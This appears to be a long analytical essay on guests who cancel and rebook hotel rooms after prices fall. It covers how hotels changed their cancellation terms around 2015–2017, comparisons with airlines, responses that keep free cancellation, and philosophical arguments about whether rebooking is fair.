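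Refundable bookings discourage price cuts only until the cancellation deadline, so someone willing to wait until the last day may still find a bargain. A seller can also aim its discounts at new customers. *Price Guarantees in Dynamic Pricing and Revenue Management* (Levin, McGill and Nediak, 2007) studies guarantees that pay out only if the price falls below a level agreed at purchase, so the seller can make small cuts without paying out. With free cancellation, guests can claim a drop of any size, though few will rebook to save €2. To gain more freedom, a hotel can put its discounts behind a rate fence or change its cancellation terms.

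Competition could push prices either way. Schwartz expects guests who keep searching to put more pressure on hotels to lower their rates. Schnitzer (1994), in *Dynamic duopoly with best-price clauses*, shows that when two competing sellers both promise refunds, the promises can help them keep prices high, because each knows that a price cut would be expensive for the other. The effect is stronger when the promise requires a seller to match a rival's lower price or release the customer. A refundable hotel booking is similar, since a guest who finds a better price at another hotel can cancel.

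But that freedom to leave also makes it riskier for a hotel to hold its price. Suppose all 60 guests would rebook if the hotel cut its price to €120. Holding at €140 would then earn €520 more than cutting, as long as every guest stayed. If four guests moved to a rival offering €120, the hotel would lose €560, and it couldn't recover the loss by reselling their rooms because it already has empty ones. Cutting would then be better, even with every guest claiming the discount. Rebooking is therefore most likely to steady prices at hotels without close competitors, or where nearby hotels are just as reluctant to cut.

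## Whether sellers respond by withdrawing flexibility

Hotels can also make cancelling harder to keep guests from rebooking when prices fall. The Atlantic argued in November 2025 that they have already done this. According to its account, which draws on Christopher Anderson of Cornell University, booking sites began rebooking customers at lower prices around 2018, and hotels responded with earlier cancellation deadlines and tiered rates that charge more for more freedom to cancel. On this view, free cancellation was a shared good that customers depleted by rebooking.

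Hotels started tightening their terms several years before 2018, which is a problem for the claim. But the tools Tingo and TRIPBAM both began in 2012, so the claim could still be right with an earlier starting point. Whether it is right then depends on whether the new terms would have hindered rebooking, and whether hotels had better reasons for introducing them.

### How hotels tightened their terms

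Hotel guests could once usually cancel without charge until 6 p.m. on the day of arrival. Lodging Magazine's *Trends in Hotel Attrition and Cancellation Revenue* describes travellers who learned to hold several reservations until 5:59 p.m. and then keep the cheapest. Hotels introduced discounted non-refundable rates like those of airlines, and from 2015 some big chains also began asking for earlier notice. Paying extra for flexibility was therefore normal before 2018. The 2017 French and British prices that Lacetera and colleagues collected show a clear premium for refundable rooms.

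*This New Hotel Fee Is Sure to Make People Angry* (White, 2015) describes a harsher policy that Hilton tried for two months in late 2015. About two dozen hotels charged guests $50 for cancelling, however soon after booking, unless they belonged to Hilton's loyalty programme. That October, Hilton's chief executive, Chris Nassetta, had complained to investors that people were trying to "game all our systems" by cancelling and rebooking. He said Hilton wasn't seeing more short-notice cancellations than usual.

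This is the best evidence for The Atlantic's claim. Nassetta, the head of a major chain, named rebooking as a problem, and a $50 fee would have stopped much of it. TRIPBAM put the average saving on an identical room at $60 a stay, so a typical rebooker would have kept only $10. But the fee wasn't aimed only at rebooking, because Nassetta also objected to guests who held rooms for long periods without paying.

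The fee apparently ended with the trial. Churchill, a journalist writing about business travel in 2018, quotes Nassetta as calling the trial a "blunt force" test and admitting that customers "hated it".

The chains instead moved their cancellation deadlines earlier. Marriott's *Updated Cancellation Policy Standard* (2017), a notice to its hotels, moved the minimum deadline to two days before arrival. Many hotels that Marriott managed itself already required 72 hours' notice, and more in big cities were about to require it. Franchised hotels, which other companies run under Marriott's brands, could ask to keep a one-day deadline.

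The new deadline applied to bookings made from 15 June 2017 at hotels in the Americas, according to CBS News' *Canceling your hotel reservation?*. Hilton introduced its own 48-hour rule in the United States and Canada on 31 July, with a penalty of one night's stay, PhocusWire reported. InterContinental Hotels Group, which owns Holiday Inn, moved its deadline only from the afternoon of arrival to 24 hours before arrival.

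Hilton's next step, which does fit The Atlantic's dates, was to begin selling flexible, semi-flexible and non-refundable rates across North America in 2018. Churchill reports that the fully flexible rate was a few percentage points above Hilton's old standard rate. The semi-flexible rate required four or five days' notice to cancel, in return for a discount of about one percentage point or more. Nassetta said cancellations had "skyrocketed" in some markets, and Churchill names rebooking tools such as Yapta and TRIPBAM as one reason.

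These terms would have affected rebooking very differently. Suppose the couple from earlier sections books three nights from 15 June at €140, and the price later falls to €125. The table shows what they would save under each kind of term, taking Hilton's "few percentage points" as 3%.

| Cancellation terms | Saving if the price falls on 10 May | Saving if it falls on the morning of 14 June |
|---|---|---|
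| Free until late on 14 June | €45 | €45 |
| Free until late on 13 June | €45 | Nothing |
| €50 fee for any cancellation | Nothing | Nothing |
| Flexible rate 3% higher, free until late on 13 June | €46, on a booking that cost €13 more | Nothing |

A hotel that mainly wanted to stop guests from rebooking would charge a cancellation fee. With a higher flexible rate, guests pay more for the right to rebook but still have it, and an earlier cancellation deadline prevents rebooking only when the price falls at the last minute.

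### Why the 48-hour deadline barely affected TRIPBAM

Some observers in 2017 thought the new deadlines were meant to stop TRIPBAM and similar tools. TRIPBAM's founder, Steve Reynolds, told PhocusWire that the deadlines had little effect because the software already stopped searching in time to avoid penalties. Reynolds had an obvious interest in reassuring clients, but the Portuguese records support him. Kmiecik and Antonio found that guests made the bookings they later replaced an average of 73 days before arrival. For a guest who booked that far ahead, moving the deadline from one day before arrival to two would shorten the time available to rebook from 72 days to 71, or by about 1.4%.

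The last day or two may matter more than one would expect from that percentage, because an earlier deadline gives a hotel an extra day to discount unsold rooms without existing guests claiming the lower price. Marriott told its hotels that the change would give revenue managers more time to "make adjustments to strategy", which could include such discounts.

Rebooking was probably not the main reason Marriott tightened its cancellation terms. Marriott justified the change by citing strong occupancy, and a nearly full hotel has few rooms to discount. Kmiecik and Antonio found that rebooking happened mostly outside the tourist season, when hotels are more willing to cut prices. A chain worried about rebooking would have had more reason to tighten terms at its quiet hotels than at its busy ones.

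The deadline affected late changes of plan much more directly. TRIPBAM analysed six million reservations from 1,500 companies and found that travellers changed or cancelled 4.9% of them within 48 hours of check-in. If each had led to a penalty, the average charge would have been $179, or $8.77 per reservation across all reservations. By comparison, TRIPBAM's estimates for rebooking identical rooms imply that hotels lose about $1.50 per reservation.

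The $8.77 is more than hotels could have gained from the new rule. Some of those guests cancelled on the last day, when they might already have owed a penalty, and many corporate contracts allowed same-day cancellation. Reynolds doubted that a hotel would try to charge a client like IBM. But even a quarter of the $8.77 would exceed the estimated loss from rebooking.

It seems much more likely that the chains weren't mainly trying to stop rebooking than that they chose a poor way to do it. Hilton had tested a fee less than two years earlier, so it already knew of a stronger deterrent.

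Reynolds was more worried about a 72-hour cancellation deadline, which he expected within about three years. That would still leave a price tracker plenty of time, so he was probably thinking of business travellers whose meetings move. Some hotels did adopt such a deadline. The Marriott rate that a FlyerTalk user copied in 2024 had a deadline three days before arrival.

### Other reasons for earlier deadlines

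In Marriott's *Second Quarter 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2017), chief executive Arne Sorenson explained to investors that the company needed to manage its rooms and avoid "walking people", which means sending guests with reservations to another hotel because theirs is full.

This happens because hotels overbook. A hotel with 100 rooms that expects eight late cancellations might accept 108 reservations. If only three guests cancel, it has to find rooms elsewhere for five. Earlier notice lets the manager anticipate the shortage and stop selling rooms. Rebooking doesn't reduce the number of guests who arrive, so it creates little of this risk, although the extra cancellations may make forecasts less accurate.

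In a notice to its own hotels, Marriott gave much the same explanation as Sorenson gave the public, blaming last-minute cancellations without mentioning rebooking. Sorenson would have been unlikely to say publicly that Marriott wanted to stop customers getting a better price, even if it did, so the notice is useful support for his account. Occupancy at Marriott's North American hotels was also close to 80% that quarter, which makes a concern about overbooking believable.

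Guests who held several rooms gave hotels another reason to tighten cancellation deadlines. Someone can still reserve three hotels for a weekend under a 48-hour deadline, but it makes them release two of the rooms while the hotels have time to resell them. CBS News also mentions people who booked a room just in case they attended a conference or family event, and people who cancelled when a competing hotel became cheaper.

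That last group complicates the test because they shop on price but don't rebook in the strict sense. Urrea, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied this behaviour in *The Effect of Pricing on Cancelations at a High-End US Hotel*, using one hotel's transactions and nearby competitors' prices. They found that a $50 higher booking price raised the hazard of cancellation (the chance that a live booking is cancelled at a given moment) by 16%, and that guests' continued search for a better price accounted for 27% of that effect.

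Price shopping therefore seems to cause some cancellations. The Atlantic's claim is more plausible if it covers everyone who cancels for a cheaper room anywhere, not just those who rebook at the same hotel, because hotels lose more when a guest goes elsewhere.

Booking sites probably contributed more by advertising free cancellation than by rebooking customers. Hotel Speak's *The Real Cost Of ‘Free’ Cancellations For Hotels* cites figures from D-EDGE, a hotel technology company, showing that customers cancelled almost 40% of reservations across all sales channels in 2018, but only 18.2% of direct ones. The article first appeared on the site of Triptease, which has a reason to make booking sites look bad because it sells tools for attracting direct bookings. But the comparison is consistent with 2016 research by Mirai, which found cancellations on Booking.com more than twice as high as on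 hotels' own websites.

Business Travel News Europe cited Mirai's figures in 2017 and concluded that the new deadlines were more likely aimed at leisure travellers using Booking.com than at TRIPBAM or Yapta. Marriott's exceptions fit that view. Its call-centre staff could waive a late-cancellation penalty for top-tier loyalty members, in bad weather or on rooms paid for with points, but not on bookings made through online travel agencies.

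Unlike the hotel chains, Booking.com added flexibility in early 2018. Its "Risk Free Reservations" programme offered free cancellation on rooms that participating hotels sold as non-refundable. If a guest cancelled, Booking.com looked for another and paid the hotel if it couldn't find one. The Atlantic, by contrast, described booking sites as using up hotels' flexibility at about that time.

Fee income is a weaker explanation. Business Travel News Europe reports that cancellation fees and charges to groups that filled too few of their rooms made up a small share of hotel revenue. Almost all of this is profit, so even small amounts are attractive. But guests can avoid the cancellation fee by cancelling earlier, and many seem to. A travel manager at the outsourcing company Capita told Churchill that its staff began cancelling sooner when hotels moved to 24-hour deadlines. *Decoding booking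 cancellations*, a study of more than two million hotel bookings in Mallorca from 2021 to 2024, also found that guests behaved strategically around the dates when penalties begin.

Riasi, Schwartz and Chen (2019), in *A Paradigm Shift in Revenue Management?*, found that hotels were experimenting with earlier deadlines but that their penalties weren't getting stricter. A hotel looking for fee income would be expected to raise both. The paper explains the difference partly through price discrimination, with cancellation terms acting as a rate fence. (Schwartz later wrote that leading chains had tightened both the deadline and the fee, so the picture may differ between the chains and hotels generally.)

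Hotels may also have tightened their terms because doing so lost them so little business. In a Business Travel Coalition poll of 216 travel managers and agency executives, 59% said they would probably move bookings away from Marriott, but six weeks after the change, Sorenson reported "really no impact on the business". Marriott had also found no material effect on bookings or cancellations in its earlier pilots in New York and Boston.

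### The pandemic reversed much of the tightening

During the pandemic, many hotels removed or relaxed their cancellation restrictions because travellers wouldn't commit to a trip otherwise. Connecting Travel's *Non-refundable hotel rates and advance bookings are returning* gives figures from Dida Travel, a wholesaler that supplies hotel rooms to travel agents and tour operators. Non-refundable bookings fell from about 59% of its sales in the first five months of 2019 to 26% in 2021, and had recovered only to 32% by the middle of 2022. Dida's founder expected the share to keep growing and said hotels were pushing hard for that.

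These are one wholesaler's sales, so they reflect what customers chose as well as what hotels offered. Still, they suggest that flexibility depends heavily on how badly hotels need guests. Hotels offered more free cancellation in the slump, then tightened as demand returned in 2022, as they had in 2017, when occupancy was high. If rebooking were the main influence, they should have been especially reluctant to offer free cancellation in the slump, because falling prices give guests more chances to rebook.

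Schwartz expected cancellation terms to return roughly to what they had been, but thought a period of lenient policies might leave guests more comfortable booking a room and continuing to search. Looser terms could therefore have made rebooking more common, whereas in The Atlantic's account rebooking came first and hotels changed their terms in response.

Rebooking probably contributed to Hilton's fee trial and perhaps to its tiered rates, but it explains little of the move to 48-hour deadlines. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would compare hotels where many guests rebook with similar hotels where few do, to see which tightened their terms more.

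### Airlines became more flexible

In 2020, when the pandemic was keeping most people at home, the largest US carriers dropped most of their change and cancellation fees, which had earned the country's airlines $2.84 billion in 2019. For comparison, White reports that the hotel industry expected to earn nearly $2.5 billion from fees of every kind in 2015.

The end of those fees made rebooking worthwhile for ordinary passengers, and by 2026 at least six price-tracking services were competing for them. The big airlines still let most main-cabin passengers cancel for credit, which is evidence against a general rule that rebooking leads sellers to withdraw flexibility. The airlines have kept stricter terms on basic economy, but those work as a rate fence, separating passengers who will accept restrictions for a lower fare from those who will pay more for flexibility. In July 2026, American again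 limited 24-hour refunds to tickets booked at least seven days before departure. That mainly affects people who book later, when there is little time left for the fare to fall.

Airlines can tolerate rebooking partly because travel credit can cost them much less than its face value. Suppose ten passengers each receive $100 in credit. Three let it expire. Five spend it on flights they would have bought anyway, which costs the airline $500 in lost sales. The other two put it towards $300 trips they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and pay the remaining $200 each in cash. If their seats would have been empty, that $400 is new revenue, and the $1,000 in credit costs the airline about $100, plus the small cost of carrying two more people. If all ten were frequent flyers who spent every dollar on trips they had already planned, the credit would cost the full $1,000.

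Credit also makes it harder for customers to switch to a competitor. A passenger who cancels a $500 Delta ticket for credit can't spend it on a $400 United flight, whereas a hotel guest who cancels a refundable room can spend the money at the hotel across the street. Free cancellation therefore exposes a hotel to competitors' price cuts in a way that credit doesn't expose an airline. This may be why airlines could relax their terms and largely leave them relaxed, while hotels went back to tightening theirs.

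An airline can discourage claims without removing the right to cancel by ending fare adjustments through customer service, as Alaska Airlines decided to do in October 2026. A passenger whose fare falls by $100 can still cancel and rebook for $100 in credit, but usually has to give up the old ticket first and may need to choose seats or buy extras again.

Fewer passengers will probably claim, because the new process takes more effort and carries some risk. Alaska may have wanted fewer claims, or just to spend less staff time on the growing number of requests from services. In either case, it restricted the easiest way to claim a fare drop but did not change its cancellation terms. United's 2026 ban on AI agents likewise restricts software without changing what passengers themselves may do.

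### Responses that keep free cancellation

Hotels can also reduce rebooking by attaching conditions to discounts. Kmiecik and Antonio recommend rate fences, such as membership, use of a mobile app or a non-refundable condition, so that fewer existing guests see or qualify for price cuts. A members' discount works badly if anyone can join for free, since existing guests can sign up and rebook immediately. A non-refundable discount works better early on, when guests still value the right to cancel, but becomes less effective just before the cancellation deadline, when their plans are firm.

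Another suggestion is to limit price cuts to 10–15% within a set period, such as the last 14 days before arrival, unless occupancy falls below a chosen level. Larger cuts would need a manager's approval. On a €140 room, the lowest price allowed without approval would be between €119 and €126. The average Portuguese rebooking followed a larger drop, of about 17%, but came 52 days before arrival, so a 14-day limit would miss most rebookings. A longer period would cover more of them, but would also stop the hotel from cutting prices enough to fill rooms when demand was weaker than expected.

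Some guests find a lower price even though the hotel hasn't cut its own. A booking site may discount the room out of its commission, or a wholesaler's rate may appear on a public site. Kmiecik and Antonio recommend checking prices across channels every day and correcting the differences. This could be one of the more useful measures, because nearly half of the rebookings came within a week of the original reservation, and it doesn't restrict guests who cancel because their plans have changed.

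A hotel can also offer a credit to guests who spot a lower price. Suppose the couple's room now costs €15 less, and the hotel offers them €20 towards dinner. If they planned to eat there anyway, this is worth more to them than rebooking. If the food costs the hotel €8, it is also cheaper for the hotel than losing €15. The original booking stays in place, so the manager's forecast doesn't change. But the couple can refuse, and a guest who plans to eat elsewhere will want the cash. The credit has to be attractive because hotel guests, unlike most airline passengers, can still cancel and get their money back.

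Offering such credits before guests ask would be much more expensive. Kmiecik and Antonio suggest that reservation systems flag bookings at risk of rebooking, but this would be difficult because, in their data, the bookings that guests later replaced had nearly the same average length of stay and party size as the others. Even if a system could identify guests three times as likely to rebook as average, about 97 in 100 of them still wouldn't, at least by the study's count. Giving all 100 a €15 credit would cost up to €1,500 and prevent about three rebookings, which cost hotels an average of €67 each.

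A lower starting price may prevent some cancellations too. Urrea and colleagues estimate that the hotel they studied could lose up to 11% of its revenue in high season by ignoring the effect of its prices on cancellations. The figure comes from a simulation for one expensive hotel, so other hotels shouldn't expect the same result. But the Portuguese guests who rebooked had also paid above-average prices at first, and some might have stopped looking if the original rate had been closer to average.

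### Which policies perform best

The best available evidence suggests that hotels with moderate cancellation policies tend to perform better financially than those with more lenient or stricter ones. This finding comes from *Go Moderate! How Hotels' Cancellation Policies Affect their Financial Performance* (Altin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a mathematical model on a random sample of more than 500 US hotels.

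Schwartz, one of the paper's four authors, had earlier described what appears to be the same study. That study measured performance by revenue per available room, which is occupancy multiplied by the average room price. A hotel that fills 80% of its rooms at an average of €140 earns €112 per available room. The study compared each hotel's figure with the average for its main competitors, so that a hotel in an expensive city wouldn't look successful just because prices there were high.

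The result makes sense because a hotel with very lenient terms gets rooms back too late to resell them, while one with very strict terms loses guests who aren't sure of their plans, including many who would have turned up. A hotel that tightens its terms to prevent a small loss from rebooking could easily lose more from guests who don't book. At the Portuguese rebooking rate, hotels lose an average of €0.63 per reservation. The average reservation is €368, so losing one customer in 500 would cost more than rebooking does.

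The comparison doesn't prove that moderate terms caused the better results, because hotels choose their own policies. A well-run hotel may choose sensible terms and also do many other things well, while a struggling one may offer free cancellation until the last minute because it needs the bookings. Kmiecik and Antonio call for hotels to test their suggested responses in experiments, which would avoid this problem. A chain could give some of its hotels a two-day cancellation deadline and similar ones a three-day deadline, then compare total revenue and the number of cancellations.

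## Arguments over whether rebooking for price is fair

Rebooking costs most hotels little and has probably had only a minor effect on their cancellation terms. That doesn't settle whether it is fair, because the amount a guest costs a hotel doesn't determine whether the guest has treated it badly. Critics also tend to combine separate complaints that rebooking harms the seller, harms other travellers, and abuses the seller's trust, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

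### The case for rebooking

The usual defence of rebooking is that the hotel offered the right to cancel, chose what to charge for it and put no limit on the reasons for using it, and that the guest deceives nobody. If all of this is true, a couple who cancel a €140 room and rebook the same room at €125 have only used a right they paid for.

Hotels mostly choose to offer free cancellation, although some do it reluctantly because their rivals do or because booking sites promote it. Even under that pressure, a hotel sets its own deadline and rate. The premise that the seller chose to offer free cancellation fails for the 24-hour rule in the United States and the 48-hour window in India, because governments imposed them on airlines. A passenger who uses one of those windows to get a lower fare has to argue from the purpose of the rule, since the airline may never have wanted to offer it.

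Most refundable rooms cost more than non-refundable ones, so guests who book them pay for the right to cancel. Sellers can reply that they set this premium to cover changes of plan, not rebooking at a lower price. But a seller who charges too little for a right normally bears the loss, as a restaurant does when customers eat more than it expected at a fixed-price buffet. The seller can then charge later customers more.

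The same buffet shows the weak point in the third premise. A restaurant that sets no limit on helpings hasn't agreed to let customers fill a suitcase. People interpret an offer by its obvious purpose, so a hotel's silence about rebooking doesn't prove that the hotel permits it. But hotels have long known about rebooking. Hilton's chief executive complained about it to investors in 2015, and the big chains still sell refundable rates without a condition against it, so they would struggle to claim that customers who rebook have misunderstood the offer.

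Rebooking is also done openly. Cudahy, writing for CNN Underscored, tells readers that they can often cancel and rebook hotel stays for free and keep the difference. The couple use their own names for both reservations, and by making a refundable booking they tell the hotel only that they currently intend to come, not that they will pay €140 whatever happens to the price. The fourth premise would fail for a guest who invented an illness to avoid a late-cancellation charge.

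Even if all four premises are true, they show only that rebooking breaks no agreement with the seller. People can still use their rights inconsiderately, and a hotel can't consent on behalf of later travellers.

### Using a right meant for changed plans

Critics argue that hotels offer free cancellation to people whose plans might change, and a couple who rebook the same stay at a lower price haven't changed their plans. On this view, the couple are like a homeowner who buys fire insurance and then burns the house down. But an insurance policy specifies the event it covers and excludes deliberate damage, while a typical cancellation clause doesn't limit the reasons a guest can cancel.

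Buyers may also have had a different purpose from the start. A travel blogger at One Mile at a Time says possible price drops are a bigger reason to book flexible rates than possible changes of plan. In the choice experiment by Masiero and colleagues, people found free cancellation more attractive when they expected a discount. If the hotel sells flexibility as insurance and the guest buys it partly as a bet on the price, neither purpose is obviously the real one. The written terms are then the fairest way to decide whether rebooking is fair, because the hotel wrote them and can change them for future guests.

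Another way to test the objection is to imagine that the couple's plans really do change. They cancel on 8 May because of a work commitment, the commitment is called off, and on 10 May they rebook the same room at €125. The hotel loses the same €15, yet hardly anyone would complain. The objection to ordinary rebooking must therefore be to the couple's motive, or to the pattern of behaviour it produces.

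A couple who cancel because of work might find the room has risen to €190 when they rebook, so on average the hotel may gain as much from such guests as it loses. But guests who cancel for price do so only when the hotel loses money by it. That makes the right to cancel more expensive to provide, which is a good reason for the hotel to charge more for it but a weaker reason to blame guests who paid what it asked.

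Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered motive in a 2016 case about goods, which the insurance broker exali describes in *BGH*. A customer ordered two mattresses from an online shop that advertised a low-price guarantee, then found them cheaper elsewhere before the legal withdrawal period ended. The customer threatened to withdraw from the purchase unless the shop paid the difference. The shop refused, the customer returned the mattresses, and the shop withheld the refund because it considered the withdrawal an abuse.

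The court sided with the customer. It held that a buyer's reasons for withdrawing generally don't matter, and that comparing prices and offering to keep the goods if the seller refunded the difference was a normal use of competition. It would make an exception only for a buyer who set out to harm or harass the seller. The ruling doesn't apply directly to hotels, because the customer's right came from the law and the couple's comes from the hotel's own terms. That difference probably helps the couple, because the hotel, unlike the shop, could have narrowed the right to cancel.

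Lawyers have found the question harder when many people at once use a right for gain. Kramer describes a dispute over German borrowers who withdrew from property loans on such a scale that the practice was nicknamed the "withdrawal joker". Consumer advocates saw a new way of enforcing borrowers' rights, while opponents considered the withdrawals abusive because of the borrowers' motive.

A hotel that objects to rebooking could add a clause under which anyone who cancels and rebooks the same stay pays the original rate. The clause would be hard to enforce, since the couple could rebook through another site or in the other partner's name. But they would then be breaking a term they had accepted, and probably deceiving the hotel, so the case for rebooking would lose two of its premises. Some hotels may leave out such a clause because it would put guests off. If so, they are using the broad wording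 to win bookings and can't fairly expect guests to act as if it were narrower.

### Harm to the seller

The hotel loses the €15 that the couple save, but causing a loss isn't always wrong. A hotel also loses money when a rival opens across the street. Critics therefore need to show that the couple gain unfairly, and they sometimes call rebooking "gaming the system", as Schwartz does.

Customers often answer that sellers change their prices all the time. Walk, in *Airlines Are Using AI to Maximize Prices*, recommends a fare tracker partly because airlines now use AI to reprice seats faster, and urges travellers to "arm up against the airlines". (Walk gets a $25 credit for each reader who signs up through the post's referral link.) Retaliation is a poor justification for rebooking, because it would justify almost any trick and wouldn't apply to a small inn that sets its prices by hand. A better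 argument is that the hotel presented €140 as the price for that day, and by 10 May was itself asking €125. A seller that adjusts its price to current demand can hardly claim that the earlier figure was the only fair one.

The seller's best reply is to reverse the roles. If the price rose to €190 and the hotel cancelled the couple's €140 booking, then offered them the same room at the new price, most people would be outraged. A hotel in France can't raise the price of a booking on its own initiative, according to European Consumer Centre France's *Cancelling a hotel or flat rental booking*. If a hotel cancels a non-refundable booking, it may have to pay back twice the guest's deposit. Critics can fairly ask why the couple may cancel to get a better price when the hotel may not.

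The couple may cancel because they paid €20 for that right, whereas the hotel paid nothing for a similar one. A hotel could buy the right to cancel by selling the room for, say, €110 on the condition that it may cancel until a week before arrival. Guests who knowingly accepted those terms would have little reason to complain if the hotel cancelled. The difference in treatment is also smaller than it looks, because the French guidance adds that a hotel may be able to cancel without compensation if the guest has paid nothing in advance.

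### Whether the guest exploits the hotel

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Some exploitation leaves the victim worse off than if they had never dealt with the exploiter. Rebooking usually doesn't do this to a hotel, because a hotel that spends €20 on cleaning and breakfast still earns €105 from a €125 room. Philosophers argue more about deals like this, where both sides gain but one may gain too little, and they disagree about what makes the split unfair.

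One proposal is to share the gains equally. If the couple value the room at €180 and it costs the hotel €20 to provide, there is €160 to share. At €140 the hotel gets €120 and the couple €40. Rebooking at €125 makes the split more equal, with €105 for the hotel and €55 for the couple. But this standard gives absurd results in other cases. It implies that a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is exploiting the seller, because the hiker values staying alive at $1 million and so receives 99.9% of the gain.

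The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a different test, under which a fair price is what the item would fetch in a competitive market where neither side lacks information or faces undue pressure. Three weeks before arrival, €125 seems to pass this test about as well as €140 did. The hotel chose that price freely, offers it to everyone, and knows far more than the couple about how many rooms it has left.

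Critics of Wertheimer object that his conditions are too strict, because some advantages in information are fair. Professors are paid for knowing things their students don't, and a person who forgets to bring lunch can't complain about paying for a sandwich. This criticism also favours the couple. If they learned of the price cut by checking repeatedly, they earned an advantage that anyone else could have had.

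Robert Goodin focuses less on prices and treats exploitation as pressing an advantage when it is inappropriate to do so, especially against someone vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. A couple who save €15 at a large hotel aren't doing this, but a guest who bargains with an innkeeper just before the cancellation deadline might be.

Benjamin Ferguson adds the condition that exploiters must believe, or have good reason to believe, that their unfair gain wrongs the other party. Guests who have read mainstream travel advice and the hotel's terms have little reason to believe that rebooking wrongs the hotel. This can excuse them from blame even if the price is unfair.

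Defenders of rebooking might also point out that the couple could cancel and stay with relatives, which would cost the hotel the whole €140 if it couldn't resell the room. It seems odd to criticise them for choosing the option that costs it only €15. Philosophers call the general principle the non-worseness claim. It holds that if someone is free not to deal with you at all, a deal that you both agree to and benefit from, and that harms nobody else, can't be morally worse than no deal. Most writers on exploitation doubt this, because it would excuse someone who sells generators at extreme prices after a disaster. The case for rebooking doesn't depend on the principle, since €125 is a fair price on most of the accounts above. Harm to others still matters, though, because a hotel might recover its loss from later guests.

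### What people think is fair in pricing

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone about whether various business actions were fair. In one example, a hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% called this unfair. The researchers concluded that people think customers and workers are entitled to the terms they are used to, and firms to their usual profit. In this view, a firm may pass on higher costs to protect that profit, but may not increase it simply by using its market power.

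Kahneman and colleagues report these opinions without claiming that they are correct. The questions were about firms, so applying the answers to a guest takes some guesswork. The closest parallel is a question about a photocopying shop that paid its employee $9 an hour when other shops had begun hiring similar workers for $7. 83% of respondents thought it unfair to cut the employee's wage to $7, but only 27% thought it unfair to hire a replacement at $7 if the employee left.

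This is awkward for people who rebook, because the couple also have an existing arrangement at the old price and use a fall in the market to pay the other side less. Cancelling and booking again makes the second reservation formally new, but few respondents would accept the wage cut just because the owner had fired the employee and then rehired them at $7 an hour. The cases differ, though, because the employee never sold the shop a right to end the arrangement and start again at a lower wage, and depends on the wage far more than a hotel depends on €15.

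Other answers favour the couple. In one question, a landlord raised a tenant's rent by an extra $40 a month because the tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move, and 91% of respondents called this unfair. Sellers complain partly that rebooking stops hotels charging more to guests who have shown that they will pay more. The hotel doesn't single out one guest as the landlord did, but the survey suggests that the public would have limited sympathy for this complaint.

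People also judge a loss more harshly than a missed gain. When a car dealer facing a shortage added $200 to the list price, 71% thought it unfair, but only 42% objected when a dealer ended a $200 discount. Similarly, a hotel might see the €15 as income it never received if the couple haven't paid yet, but would be more likely to see it as money taken away if it had already charged €140 to their card. This may explain why people disagree about rebooking, but it doesn't settle whether rebooking is fair, since the sum is the same in both cases.

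Kahneman and colleagues add that people treat familiar terms as a standard because the terms are normal, not necessarily because they are just. In *What Makes a Price Fair?* (2018), Herz and Taubinsky later studied how experience in a market shapes what people consider a fair price. Travellers who see room rates change every day may no longer think either side is entitled to the first price. Researchers could survey them directly about rebooking.

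In the 1986 results, 79% of respondents accepted that a grocer whose wholesale cost for lettuce rose by 30 cents a head could raise the price by the same amount. The public would probably also accept a hotel charging more for flexible rates if rebooking seriously reduced its profits, but a loss as small as the Portuguese hotels' would do little to justify a large increase.

### Harm to other travellers

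If hotels recover the cost of rebooking from their customers, guests who rebook gain at the expense of those who don't. Suppose 20 of a hotel's 100 refundable guests each save €15, and the hotel adds €3 to every refundable booking to recover the €300. Each of the 20 is still €12 ahead, while each of the other 80 is €3 worse off. Many of the 80 will not have known that prices can fall, or will not have had time to check. Some people would call that unfair, though most sales and discount codes also favour people who know about them and have time to look.

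If all 100 guests rebook, the hotel has to add €15, so nobody gains, and each guest has spent time worth perhaps €2. They would all have been better off if none of them had rebooked, yet each does better by rebooking because one guest's decision barely changes what the hotel charges. This fits the definition of a collective action problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. The loss in this example is small, but it would be larger if the hotel stopped cutting its prices.

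Comparing free cancellation to an overgrazed common exaggerates the problem, though The Atlantic suggests the comparison by describing a shared good that has been depleted. In a tragedy of the commons, unrestricted use exhausts a resource that is open to everyone. Hotels own their rooms, charge for flexibility and can offer more of it again when they want to, as many did in the pandemic. It's also not clear that people who rebook are free riding on others' restraint, because most guests who don't rebook just haven't checked the price again and aren't trying to protect free cancellation for others.

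A guest might still argue that one rebooking is too small to matter. The average Portuguese hotel took more than 1,000 reservations a year, so recovering €15 from the next year's guests would cost each of them less than 1.5 cents. But together they would still pay €15, so the rebooking would harm them, though each only very slightly.

Changes to cancellation terms raise a different problem, because a hotel either moves its deadline or doesn't. Suppose a chain would tighten its terms after 1,000 rebookings, and that this would cost later travellers €10,000 in total. A guest who doesn't know how many others have rebooked might put the chance of being the thousandth at one in 1,000. The expected harm is then €10, which is a serious cost to set against a €15 saving. If there is only a one in 20 chance that the chain would react to rebooking at all, the expected harm falls to 50 cents. The lower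 figure seems closer to the truth, since late cancellations and high occupancy explain the tightening in 2017 better than rebooking does.

Philosophers dispute whether such averages are a good guide. Mark Budolfson argues that supply chains contain buffers, so people who know about them can be confident that their own purchase is far from any threshold. Richard Yetter Chappell discusses this argument in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), and replies in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that the best reasons for one person not to bother are usually equally good reasons for the whole group. If the hotel chain is at 200 rebookings and its limit is 1,000, neither one more nor another hundred does harm, so what each guest may do doesn't conflict with what guests should do together.

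Other philosophers have looked for reasons that don't depend on making a difference. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) uses Derek Parfit's example of 10,000 people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. Each pint gives each man only one extra drop. Nefsky argues that donors aren't doing their part in a shared effort by adding a pint that truly helps nobody, because such a pint isn't part of that effort. Donors who only want to express concern could do so just as well by holding up a banner.

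The same applies to a guest who refuses to rebook to protect free cancellation. If the refusal has no chance of influencing the hotel, it protects nothing, and the guest could show as much support by writing to the hotel. Nefsky does think that an act can help bring about a result without being decisive. Katz similarly argues that a purchase can help cause a wrong even if the outcome would have been the same without it. On these views, guests who rebook could share responsibility if rebooking led hotels to withdraw flexibility, though there is little evidence so far that it has.

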